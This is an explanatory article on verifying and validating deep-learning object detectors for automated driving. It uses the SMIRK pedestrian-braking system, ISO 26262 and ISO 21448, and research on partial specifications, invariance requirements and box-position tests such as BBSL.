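# Verifying and validating deep-learning object detection in automated driving

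## How a camera-based detector is trained, and what verification and validation ask of it

Object detection means finding the objects in an image and assigning each one to a class, such as pedestrian, car or traffic sign. Automatic emergency braking and driverless vehicles both depend on it. Driverless vehicles usually combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Current detectors are deep neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers. Training on labelled example images sets these numbers. A trained detector takes a camera image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

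Carmakers have an established procedure for showing that a safety-related part does its job. Engineers write requirements that state what the part must do, precisely enough to test, and then test the part against them. This procedure fits a detector badly because its developers supply pictures of pedestrians instead of writing down what a pedestrian looks like. People disagree about whether to repair the procedure, work around it or replace it, and a concrete example makes the dispute easier to follow.

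### From camera image to brakes

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system down to its training settings. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system for country roads. It exists only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever putting it in a real car, so it is a poor guide to how well production systems work. The paper is still a good guide to how the parts of such a system connect.

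The detector is trained on images with labels, known as the ground truth. For each pedestrian, a label records the class and four numbers: the horizontal and vertical position of the centre of a box around the person, and the box's width and height. People usually draw these boxes by hand, but SMIRK's simulator produces the labels automatically. SMIRK's network has 191 layers and about 7.5 million adjustable parameters. The training procedure takes eight images at a time, computes the network's output and compares it with the labels. A formula called the loss expresses the disagreement as one number. SMIRK uses binary cross-entropy: if *p* is the network's score for "pedestrian here", the loss is −ln *p* where there is a pedestrian and −ln(1 − *p*) where there is none. For a real pedestrian, the loss is about 0.11 at a score of 0.9 and about 2.3 at a score of 0.1. Detectors of this family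 also add a penalty for a badly placed box. The procedure then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would lower the loss and moves on to the next eight images. SMIRK's training went through the whole set of images ten times.

No one writes a rule about heads, legs or clothing. Training produces a set of parameters that gave a low loss on the training images. Expecting a low loss on other images means assuming that they come from the same distribution. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, note that real applications often violate this assumption, and that for a car, a change of weather or camera set-up can be enough to do so.

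Suppose a pedestrian steps onto the road 60 metres ahead. The detector divides the image into a grid and predicts boxes, with confidence scores, for each cell. Neighbouring cells often produce boxes for the same person, so non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the best box remaining. If two people are walking shoulder to shoulder, this can delete the box for one of them. According to *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), most detectors built on convolutional networks, the standard design for images, still rely on this step. The YOLO26 detector is trained to return one box per object without it.

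The software also discards every box whose score is below a confidence threshold. SMIRK's developers set this threshold at 0.448 because that value kept false detections to about one per thousand images in a set held back from training.

A box can appear in one image and vanish in the next, so most systems add a tracker, which links boxes across successive images into one object with a position and a speed. Trackers also make mistakes. *OpenPodcar2* (2026) describes a research vehicle that combines a detector from the same YOLO family with off-the-shelf trackers, which run fast enough but sometimes match a pedestrian to the wrong earlier track. The tracker's list of objects goes to the planner, the software that decides where the vehicle drives and how fast. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) groups the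 possible errors in that list into missing or imaginary objects, wrong positions or speeds, and wrong classes.

SMIRK does less than this. Its radar handles the tracking, and its planner amounts to one rule. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit in under four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to the detector. If the detector returns a pedestrian, and a check for unfamiliar images does not flag the image, the car brakes at full force. At 70 km/h, the highest speed in SMIRK's intended use, the car travels about 78 metres in four seconds.

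### Scoring the boxes

To score a detector, testers must first decide when a predicted box counts as correct. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover together. For example, if the true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and a predicted box of the same size is 10 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 square pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. If the predicted box is 20 pixels off, the IoU falls to 2,000 / 6,000, or 0.33.

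A common convention, which Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, set out, counts a box as a true positive if its IoU with a true box exceeds 0.5, and as a false positive otherwise. A labelled object without a matching box is a false negative. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the share of the real objects that it finds, TP / (TP + FN). Both depend on the confidence threshold. In an invented test with ten labelled pedestrians, the numbers might run like this:

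| Confidence threshold | Boxes kept | Correct boxes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 9 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

With a lower confidence threshold, the detector finds more pedestrians but also produces more false detections. For a braking system, this means fewer failures to brake for a pedestrian but more hard braking when nothing is there.

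Plotting precision against recall at every value of the threshold gives a curve. The area under it is the average precision for one class, and the mean over all classes is the mean average precision, or mAP. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) explains that some benchmarks also average over several IoU cut-offs. On COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, the five sizes of Jocher and colleagues' detector score between 40.9 and 57.5 out of 100. The score is useful for ranking networks, but it is less informative about a detector in a car, which runs at a single threshold.

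Even a simple count of false positives can mislead. Borg and colleagues show two SMIRK detections that count as false positives because their IoUs are 0.3 and 0.4, although each box lies on a real pedestrian and braking would have been right. In the first case the label itself is doubtful, because a single pixel below the visible arm probably stretched the ground-truth box far beyond what a person would draw. Averages can also hide weaknesses. SMIRK's detector had a recall of 0.98 across its final test images, but 0.84 on the 1,031 images where the pedestrian touched the edge of the frame.

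### Requirements and the two meanings of "validation"

Automotive engineers commonly organise development along the V-model. Down the left arm of the V, they break the vehicle's task into requirements for systems and then for components. Up the right arm, they test each level against its requirements, starting with the components and ending with the whole vehicle.

Engineers derive safety requirements from hazards, the ways in which the vehicle could cause harm. SMIRK's developers identified two: missing a pedestrian, and "ghost braking", which is an emergency stop with no pedestrian there. Engineers use the hazards to set safety goals for the vehicle. In SMIRK, the safety goal is the top-level requirement that the vehicle brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Engineers then set numerical requirements for components. For objects less than four seconds away, SMIRK's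 detector must find 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres, miss no more than 7% within 50 metres, produce at most one false positive per thousand images, and place each pedestrian to within 50 centimetres.

All of this applies only within the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, light, speeds and traffic for which the makers intend the system. SMIRK's ODD is very small. It covers single-lane rural asphalt roads with clear markings, in clear daylight with the sun overhead, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. Night-time images fall outside this ODD, so failing on one would not violate any requirement.

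Verification means checking, with objective evidence, that a component or system meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that the requirements suit the intended use, so that a vehicle that meets them is safe on the road. Smrčka (2022), in *VALU3S Vocabulary*, traces both definitions to international standards, and *Parking Space Ground Truth Test Automation by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the usual short form: "Are we building the system right?" for verification and "Are we building the right system?" for validation.

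SMIRK's tests illustrate the difference between verification and validation. To verify the detector as a component, engineers from a company that had taken no part in training it ran it on 208,884 images that the developers had set aside throughout, showing simulated people who appeared nowhere in the training set. On its own, the detector failed one requirement because it produced 2.1 false positives per thousand images within 80 metres, where the limit was one. Adding the check for unfamiliar images reduced that figure to 0.15 but raised the share of pedestrians missed within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%, which was still under the limit. The team then ran the whole system through 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. It detected the pedestrian at the first possible moment in every encounter, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one case the pedestrian started 20 metres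 away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. The detector had met its requirement, so a collision like that raises the validation question of whether the requirements and the limits of the ODD are the right ones.

Machine-learning papers use "validation" in a different sense from safety engineers. Developers hold back part of their data from training and use it to tune their choices. SMIRK's developers held back 27,843 images, about a fifth of their development images, and used them to pick the 0.448 threshold. A good score on such a set is evidence about how the detector performs on images much like the training images, but it is not validation in the safety engineer's sense. A reader who meets the phrase "validated on 27,843 images" needs to know which sense the writer meant.

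### Harm from faults and harm without them

Two international standards cover different parts of the problem. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken camera cable or a programming error that drops a box from the list. Engineers rate each hazard by how often the vehicle is exposed to it, how well a driver could control it and how severe the harm would be. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) explains that these ratings together give an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development and testing. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management.

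The driver's ability to respond affects this rating for a detector's failures. SMIRK's developers judged a missed pedestrian highly controllable, since the driver can still brake, and ghost braking hardly controllable at all. Without a driver, a missed pedestrian can no longer be rated highly controllable for that reason. The standard is under revision, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* had reached the draft stage by October 2026.

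A detector can also cause harm when nothing has broken. For example, low sun shining into the lens can remove the contrast between a pale coat and the road, so that a network running exactly as its developers built it returns no box around the person. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers this case. Its central term is functional insufficiency, which means a limit in what a system can perceive or do, or a gap in its specification, that leads to hazardous behaviour without any fault. A triggering condition, here the glare, activates the insufficiency. In the standard's cause-and-effect model, the detector's wrong output then contributes to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, and harm follows if somebody is in the way and nobody regains control in time. The standard identifies machine learning as an area where such causes are particularly relevant.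 A later document, ISO/PAS 8800, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. Under ISO 21448, engineers use verification to test known hazardous scenarios and validation to look for unknown ones.

### What a successful check looks like

ISO excludes airbags from this second standard on the grounds that well-trusted methods for verifying and validating them already exist. A simplified example with invented figures shows why such methods work for an airbag trigger. Suppose the trigger must fire within 10 milliseconds once deceleration has stayed above 30 g for 5 milliseconds, and must not fire otherwise. An engineer checks that it does not fire at 29 g, or at 31 g for 4 milliseconds, and that it fires within the time limit at 31 g for 6 milliseconds. The program compares a measured number with a fixed one, in a few lines of code that a reviewer can read. Passing tests on both sides of each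 boundary therefore supports a conclusion about all the untested values.

Validation comes afterwards, with crash tests and drives over potholes and kerbs. If a pothole sets off the airbag even though the trigger meets its requirement, the requirement is wrong, so the engineers change the 30 or the 5 and test again. SMIRK also has a requirement that its detector identify pedestrians regardless of their appearance. But that requirement doesn't provide a pair of images, one just inside the definition of "pedestrian" and one just outside, to match the trigger's test values of 29 and 31. Hoss and colleagues report the view that nobody can write a specification for perception complete enough to supply such a pair.

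## Why labelled images do not state a requirement

Engineers in the car industry made an early version of the claim that nobody can fully specify perception. ISO published the first edition of ISO 26262 in November 2011, and in 2012 Spanfelner, Richter and four colleagues from the testing company TÜV SÜD and the supplier Bosch examined how driver assistance systems could comply with it. In *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, they concluded that these systems depend on "insufficient" models of the world, meaning models whose assumptions will sometimes be false. They did not expect better sensors or faster computers to remove the problem.

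### From a safety goal to a set of examples

Engineers refine a safety goal in steps. Nobody can directly test the goal "prevent unintended activation of the emergency brake", because "unintended" has no technical meaning yet. So the engineers restate it as "the brake must not activate if the system has detected no obstacle". This assumes that braking without an obstacle is unintended. The next step needs an assumption that connects "obstacle" with something a sensor can measure. For antilock brakes and stability control, engineers can make these connections from the physics of the vehicle and derive complete technical specifications.

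Object recognition has no equivalent of that physics. Engineers can list some features that distinguish pedestrians from other things and collect examples. Spanfelner and colleagues call such a model underspecified because every image has a correct answer, but engineers have those answers for only a sample of images.

Mathematically, a specification is a function *f* that gives a required output *f*(*x*) for each input *x*. To verify a component on *x*, a tester compares the component's output with *f*(*x*), which is possible only where *f*(*x*) is defined. A set of *n* labelled images defines *f* for only *n* inputs, so the component can neither meet nor violate the specification on any other image. Even thousands of hours of labelled driving video would cover only a very small part of what a camera might see.

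A program can match every label in the training set and still never find a pedestrian on a real road. For example, it could store each training image with its boxes, return those boxes when it receives the same image again, and return nothing for any other image.

The six engineers use a less absurd case as an illustration, a straight line fitted to points that lie on a sine curve. Suppose the points are at *x* = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The line *y* = *x* matches sin *x* there to within 0.005, and it also passes a check at 0.25, which was not used in the fit. But at *x* = 3, the line gives 3 and the sine is 0.14.

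Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, applied the argument to machine learning. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers specify a component's behaviour completely and check each stage of development against the one before. An assessor can then follow a chain from the code through the requirements to the hazard behind them. A training set breaks this chain because it necessarily leaves out most inputs, may not be representative of them, and may contain few dangerous situations, which are rare.

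Training adjusts the network until its outputs largely match the labelled examples, so this match is not independent evidence and does not verify the network. Images held back from training are better evidence, but they are still samples and do not define the required output for images that nobody collected.

### Four difficulties behind "no specification"

Engineers who complain that a detector has no specification may be referring to any of four problems, and solving one would not solve the others.

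The class itself may lack a complete definition. Salay and colleagues describe "pedestrian" as a human category and cite psychological evidence that rules only partly capture such categories, so people also need examples. They suggest that this may make machine learning necessary for perception. If so, the same limits of rules that make a learned detector necessary also prevent it from being fully specified.

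Instructions for labellers can also be ambiguous. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *RE for AI in Practice*, interviewed 20 people from six companies and four research organisations about these instructions. One uncertainty was whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. A data scientist said that guidelines cannot both be concise and cover every detail, and a quality expert with 18 years' experience said that "images are inherently ambiguous". Labellers told to mark only the visible parts of an object can still draw different boxes.

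Even a perfect definition would not settle what the detector should do with images outside the dataset. Traffic regulations fix the shape, colour and lettering of a stop sign, but the detector receives pixels, and no regulation lists the pixel patterns that a stop sign produces when it is half covered in snow. In *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) call the training data an "implicit specification" and note that it is not mathematically precise. They contrast this with control, where engineers can usually write the desired behaviour as mathematics, for example as a maximum distance from the centre of the lane. The world also changes after the developers have collected their images. Marko and colleagues, writing during the Covid-19 pandemic, give the example of pedestrians who had all started wearing masks.

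Reviewers also cannot trace a requirement to a particular part of the network. In the airbag trigger, a reviewer can point to the line of code that contains the 30 g limit. SMIRK's detector has about 7.5 million parameters, and none of them contains the requirement to detect pedestrians 80 metres away. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, treat this as a separate obstacle from the missing specification. They argue that if a pedestrian classifier were readable, a reviewer could spot bad logic in it without a written specification, because everybody is an expert on what pedestrians look like.

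Finally, retraining produces a different network, because many sets of parameters give a low loss and training settles on one of them. Salay and colleagues note that the result can differ even when the training data stay the same, which makes it hard to reuse an earlier safety assessment.

Overall scores hardly show this. In one test in *Order Matters* (2026), four detectors were each trained three times on COCO with different random seeds, which fix the random choices made during training. The standard deviation of the average precision was only 0.06 to 0.15 points on a scale of 100. In *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025), five training runs of one detector on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, gave an mAP of 51.46 ± 0.82.

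Two networks with similar scores can miss different people. Suppose an old detector finds 92 of 100 pedestrians and its successor finds 94. The new one may have gained two and lost none, or gained eight and lost six. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image classification, defines a "negative flip" as an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of tested inputs that flip this way, which is 0% in the first case and 6% in the second. Researchers are still looking for ways to reduce these flips, including those that occur when developers add new classes to a classifier (*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, 2025). For a safety engineer, the old test results no longer hold for the six lost pedestrians.

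Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), all from the supplier DENSO, divide the problem differently in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*. They list missing requirements, missing design specifications, lack of interpretability and lack of robustness (tiny changes to an image can alter the output). They recommend recording the training data, settings and random seeds so that a team can reproduce a network, but retraining it on additional images will still produce a new one.

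### How much of ISO 26262 still applies

Salay and colleagues also checked how well the standard's software techniques suit a learned component. The first edition lists 75 techniques, of which 34 apply to single software units and the rest to the architecture that connects them. They assessed only the 34 because they assumed that ordinary code connects the learned components.

Some techniques, such as boundary-value testing and fault injection, carry over unchanged, mostly because they treat the unit as a closed box. In fault injection, engineers damage the unit on purpose, for instance by breaking connections in a network, and watch what happens. Other techniques need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which colleagues read the code together. About 40% of the techniques do not apply.

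That figure makes the loss look larger than it is. One technique that does not apply is a ban on using the same variable name for several purposes. The ban prevents confusion in program code but has no meaning for a network. Salay and colleagues recommend that the standard require the intent of such rules, in this case a clear implementation, instead of the specific technique. However, most of the highly recommended techniques that still apply belong to the lower integrity levels, where the risk is smaller.

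In their 2018 follow-up, Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 methods and estimated how much damage each obstacle does on its own. They use "verification" to mean only reviews and analysis of the design and code, and count testing separately. The shares below are averages over the four integrity levels, and a highly recommended method counts twice as much as a recommended one.

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
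|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a readable implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but an unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

With a complete specification, therefore, nearly all the testing methods would still apply, but only about a quarter of the reviews and analyses would. A neural detector has neither a complete specification nor a readable implementation, so the lower figure in each column is the most that could apply to it, 26% of the reviews and analyses and 52% of the testing methods. These percentages count the methods that two researchers judged applicable. They do not measure how many dangerous errors the other methods would have caught.

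### What practitioners report

Most of the evidence on how developers cope comes from the Swedish car industry. For the 2018 review *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg and colleagues held six workshops with industry partners. The participants wanted to know what ISO 26262's demand for complete test coverage could mean for a neural network, and whether they might treat a misclassification as a hardware failure, since the standard sets numerical targets for hardware failures. Writing verifiable low-level requirements appeared to be one of the greatest challenges.

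The same project surveyed 49 practitioners in safety-critical industries, 20 of them in automotive. They rated requirements specification as important, but robustness stood out more, with 29 calling it extremely important. Borg and colleagues also reviewed 64 papers and found that none proposed a solution for requirements specification. However, their review excluded papers on requirements engineering that did not also cover verification, validation or safety analysis, which weakens this finding.

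*Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) shows in more detail where the usual process stops working. It draws on seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies, held between December 2021 and April 2022. The upper levels of the V-model still worked for these developers. One described starting with a limit of one collision in a billion hours, choosing an architecture, and dividing the limit among its parts.

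Requirements became hard to specify at the level of the learned component. One interviewee could work out roughly how accurate a function had to be, but not how precisely labellers had to draw their boxes to achieve it. Another asked how to show that a dataset covers enough variety of children, and whether to judge that by the size of the box, the surroundings or something else. A third asked whether a recall of 100% would be good enough if precision were only 50%. Some customers sent clear requirements that proved impossible to meet with the data they supplied. One developer ruled out the classical approach of breaking requirements down through the V-model, and expected to start with rough requirements and refine them through road tests.

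More recent interviews suggest that even written requirements may not stay accurate. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, spoke to 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025. They describe "semantic drift", in which developers retrain or extend a model and the documents no longer match what it does. Updates then arrive faster than teams can verify them, so checks of the new behaviour pile up.

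These studies agree, but they are not fully independent, because several come from overlapping research groups in Gothenburg and drew on the same regional industry. The interviews also record what developers find hard but do not measure how often their detectors fail as a result. Still, researchers elsewhere describe the same gap. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) adds that without specifications for learned modules, engineers lose the basis for unit tests and modular design.

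### Does the argument prove too much?

Salay and colleagues accept that a detector does have a requirement, which is to identify pedestrians. The requirement is abstract, but it is complete at that level of abstraction, and engineers can trace it to the hazard of hitting someone. A detector can also fail to meet it. A person who looks at an image and the detector's boxes can usually tell whether the detector missed somebody, and SMIRK's testers found that its detector exceeded a numerical limit on false positives.

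A formula from requirements engineering helps to show what is missing. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, apply it to a simulated car with a pedestrian detector and automatic braking:

*D*, *S* ⊨ *R*

*R* is the requirement, such as that the car avoids hitting pedestrians. *D* is the set of assumptions about the surroundings, such as that the pedestrian is visible. *S* is the specification of what the machine must do. *D*, *S* ⊨ *R* means that whenever *D* and *S* hold, *R* holds too. In a learned system, engineers can write down *R* and at least part of *D*, but *S* is often underspecified because the system learns its behaviour from data.

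Engineers can still test *R* directly. Bennaceur and colleagues used a program that combined pedestrian size, clothing, crossing direction and weather into simulated scenarios. It found cases in which the car failed to brake properly, including some with children, some with people crossing from left to right and some in bad weather. The team set aside failures in extreme fog, which it regarded as a sign that *D* needed tighter limits. The team does not claim that the search finds every failure. Labelled images and a human judge are therefore enough to show that a detector is wrong, but without *S*, a run of successes gives no logical guarantee about untested scenarios.

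A second objection is that ordinary software has incomplete specifications too. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes safety requirements for systems with learned parts as scattered across regulations, incident reports, operating procedures and unspoken expectations. Most of these sources existed long before neural networks. Even an airbag's specification can be incomplete. Spanfelner and colleagues cite a case that reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2009, in which a pothole produced the acceleration that the designers had assumed meant a crash. The software fired the airbag, apparently just as its specification required, and an accident followed.

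The six engineers argued that ISO 26262 had to cover insufficient models, because a standard that excluded them would logically have to exclude airbags too. ISO later covered such harm in a separate standard, ISO 21448. But the engineers also distinguished an airbag's model from an underspecified one. An airbag's designers know before they build it that its triggering depends on acceleration, so they can study which other events produce similar values, and the ambiguous range is usually small. With an underspecified model, nobody can judge the error in advance, even in theory, because engineers arrive at the model only by fitting it to the samples.

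Engineers can also fit a model by adjusting a few parameters by hand, so this difference does not separate neural networks from all other software. Driver assistance already had problems with incomplete classes and unseen inputs before deep learning. One of the 2012 examples is a radar-based emergency brake that may mistake a drink can or a manhole cover for a car.

With deep learning, nobody writes down how the gaps get filled. The radar engineers might decide to ignore everything that is not moving. A reviewer can read that crude rule, see that the brake will ignore stopped cars, and object. When training fills the same kind of gap in a detector, the result is spread over millions of parameters, and the next training run may fill it differently.

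A detector also has no dividing line like the airbag trigger's 30 g limit, either in a written requirement or in readable code, so the reasoning that made the trigger easy to test doesn't apply. A detector that finds a man in a grey coat at 40 metres and at 60 may still miss him at 50, and no one can rule that out by reading the requirement or the network.

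## Writing partial requirements for a learned detector

A requirement can be useful without fully describing a pedestrian. Most people would agree that a cyclist does not turn into a pedestrian and back within a tenth of a second, or that adding faint noise to a photograph does not remove the people in it. Each statement applies to countless images that nobody has collected.

Salay and Czarnecki built a proposal on this. Their amended version of ISO 26262 asks developers for the strongest partial specification they can write, together with requirements on the dataset. A partial specification is a constraint, written in a formal language, that every correct pair of input and output must satisfy. The stronger it is, the less it leaves for training to settle. Developers can use it to find bad labels, add a penalty to the loss when the network breaks it, test the trained network against it and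 check outputs while the car drives. (Where a complete requirement would do, for instance one about obstacles of any kind, Salay and Czarnecki want ordinary code instead of a learned component.)

### Conditions on "pedestrian" and the grounding problem

The general form comes from conventional software. Let *F* be the function that the network computes, *I* an image, *pre* a condition on the image and *post* a condition on the image and the output together:

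for every *I*: if *I* satisfies *pre*, then (*I*, *F*(*I*)) satisfies *post*

A complete specification leaves exactly one permitted output for each permitted image. A partial one leaves at least one and may leave many.

For a classifier that only answers whether an image shows a pedestrian, engineers can write conditions of two simpler kinds:

- sufficient: if *I* satisfies *C*, then *F*(*I*) = yes
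- necessary: if *F*(*I*) = yes, then *I* satisfies *C*

Salay and Czarnecki's sufficient condition for a pedestrian is an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, appropriately connected, in a standing posture. This is not a necessary condition, because a person in a wheelchair is also a pedestrian. Their necessary condition is a height of less than 8 feet (about 2.4 metres), which is not sufficient because a letterbox also meets it. An object that meets the sufficient condition is therefore a pedestrian, one that fails the necessary condition is not, and the remaining cases are left to the training examples.

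Neither condition always holds, and exceptions include mannequins and stilt walkers. Salay and Czarnecki say that the conditions hold "with high likelihood", and they suggest adding constraints from the surroundings, for example that a pedestrian cannot be inside a shop window.

To use a condition, a program also has to evaluate it on an actual image. That is feasible for height. If the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels and lidar puts an object 30 metres away, a box 120 pixels high corresponds to 120 × 30 / 1,000 = 3.6 metres, so the object is too tall to be a pedestrian. The sufficient condition is much harder. In logical notation it looks roughly like this:

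*Object*(*I*) ∧ ∃ *l*, *l′*, *t*, *a*, *a′*, *h* in *I*: *Leg*(*l*) ∧ *Leg*(*l′*) ∧ *Torso*(*t*) ∧ *Arm*(*a*) ∧ *Arm*(*a′*) ∧ *Head*(*h*) ∧ *Connected*(…) ∧ *l* ≠ *l′* ∧ *a* ≠ *a′*

The formula defines "pedestrian" through "leg", "torso", "arm" and "head", but nobody can completely specify these four concepts either. For example, nobody can completely define which pixels make up a leg. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem.

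Salay and Czarnecki propose a language closer to images, such as a jointed wire-frame figure that software can fit to the pixels. An older technique, the Deformable Part Model, had already found pedestrians this way by treating a body as parts in a flexible arrangement. Developers train that model partly on examples, so part of the definition still comes from data, but they accept it as a specification because people can inspect it.

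### Requirements that compare two outputs

Another kind of requirement avoids words like "leg" altogether. Instead of describing a pedestrian, engineers describe a change to the image and how the output should respond. If *g* is the change to the image and *g′* the matching change to the output, an equivariant is the rule

*F*(*g*(*I*)) = *g′*(*F*(*I*)) for every *I*

An invariant is the special case in which the output should not change, so *F*(*g*(*I*)) = *F*(*I*). For example, adding light snow to a street scene should not change which objects the detector finds.

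A detector has several outputs, and a change to the image should not always affect them all in the same way. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) worked this out for an object that moves across the image. Its box must move by the same amount, while the size of the box and the class label stay the same. The detector must also find the same objects as before. If the change is faint noise, every output must stay the same.

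They tested YOLO v4, an earlier detector in the YOLO family, against the noise requirement on one street photograph. Using an image-quality formula, they estimated that people can't see noise up to a variance of 0.067. At a variance of only 0.001, the detector labelled a sign as a traffic light and found a car that it had missed in the original photograph.

Finding the car was an improvement, but it also broke the requirement. The two images look identical to a person, so the detector's differing outputs cannot both be right. An invariant can therefore expose an error without labels, although it doesn't identify which output is wrong. The trial used only one photograph, so it could show that such errors exist but not how common they are.

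Invariants also need limits. Salay and Czarnecki give the example that moving an image's content one pixel to the right should not change whether it shows a pedestrian. If the shift is repeated enough times, the pedestrian leaves the image, but under the rule the answer must still be "yes". An invariant for added snow has the same problem, because enough snow hides the pedestrian completely.

### Taking the limits from human sight

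In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) set the limit on image change at the point where people start to make mistakes. They measure changes as different as frost and blur on a common scale of visual change, Δ*v*, which uses two existing image-quality formulas. One estimates whether people can see the change at all, and the other, Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), estimates how much of the original image's visual information survives.

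- Δ*v* = 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image
- Δ*v* = 1 − VIF otherwise

They chose eight image changes that a checklist of computer-vision hazards linked to possible danger: colour shifts, colour jitter, contrast, brightness, defocus blur, frost, JPEG compression and random noise. About 2,000 people recruited online looked at photographs for 200 milliseconds each and said whether they saw a car. Each type of change had 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged each image, which gave 80,000 answers.

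The team sorted the pairs by Δ*v* and looked for two points. Below *t*c, people's accuracy had not fallen significantly. Below *t*p, neither had the share of images on which they gave the same answer as for the original. For frost, *t*c was 0.84 and *t*p was 0.91. Two requirements follow for any model that does the same task:

- Correctness-preservation: accuracy on altered images with Δ*v* ≤ *t*c must be at least as high as on the originals.
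- Prediction-preservation: on altered images with Δ*v* ≤ *t*p, the model must keep its original answer at least as often as it does on barely altered ones.

Labels are needed to check accuracy but not to check whether answers stay the same. In a small example from the paper, ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, met the accuracy requirement but failed prediction-preservation. It was right on a third of a few car photographs and on a third of their brightened or darkened versions, so its accuracy did not drop, even though it was wrong most of the time. It failed prediction-preservation because it kept its original answer on all three of the least altered images but on only five of the six altered images overall.

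Hu and colleagues then tested 13 trained models, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. The size of the failures varied widely. Among the models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 99.57% to 99.07% under frost. The accuracy of one model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of very small images, fell from 99.36% to 91.33% when the contrast changed.

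The statistical rule makes the main result look worse than it is. To pass, a model's estimated loss of accuracy plus 1.645 standard deviations had to be zero or less. Under random noise, ResNet50 lost 0.45 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.61, so it failed with a score of 0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61 = 1.45. Even a model with no measured loss would fail unless its standard deviation were zero. The human limits were set the opposite way, with people counted as unaffected until their accuracy had clearly dropped. On prediction-preservation, several ImageNet models did slightly better than their targets, but not by enough to pass with confidence.

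The thresholds also apply only to the task and kind of image tested. For CIFAR-10 images, both frost limits were 0.61. A carmaker would therefore need to repeat the experiment for its own task and images, although Hu and colleagues expect the results to carry over between road scenes from the same area if the cameras are similar.

Most importantly, this experiment tested image classification. The participants and models had to say whether a picture contained a car, without having to find it or draw a box around it. *DecompoVision* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to object detection by splitting detection into simpler subtasks, each with its own requirements from human data.

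### Requirements about the position of a box

Engineers can also write requirements directly about boxes. A box is four numbers, so a program can evaluate such a requirement without a definition of what a leg looks like. Tanaka, Aoki and colleagues wrote requirements of this kind in their Bounding Box Specification Language (BBSL) in *Specification Based Testing of Object Detection for Automated Driving Systems via BBSL* (2023). BBSL treats each box as a pair of intervals, one horizontal and one vertical. Two intervals [*a*₁, *a*₂] and [*b*₁, *b*₂] overlap if *b*₁ ≤ *a*₂ and *a*₁ ≤ *b*₂.

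Their simplest specification defines when the car must stop for a vehicle ahead. Nearby vehicles reach lower in the camera image, so the stopping zone is the band from pixel row 275 to row 375, at the bottom of the image. The car must stop if the vehicle's bounding box reaches this band. A program tests a detector by applying the rule to the true box and to the detector's box. The detector passes if both give the same answer.

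This can give a different result from a test based on IoU. Suppose a true box covers rows 200 to 280, and the detector's box has the same left, right and top edges but ends at row 272. The IoU is 72/80, or 0.9, which is high. But the true box reaches the stopping zone and the detector's box does not, so the car would fail to stop. A box in the right rows but too far to the left might have an IoU of only 0.4 and still lead to the correct decision.

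Tanaka and colleagues tested this specification on 2,736 labelled vehicles from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, and compared the results with those from an IoU threshold of 0.6. The detector was a version of YOLO v3.

| Correct decision | Passes both tests | Passes BBSL only | Passes IoU only | Fails both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not stop | 1,744 | 345 | 4 | 74 |
| Stop | 404 | 34 | 28 | 103 |

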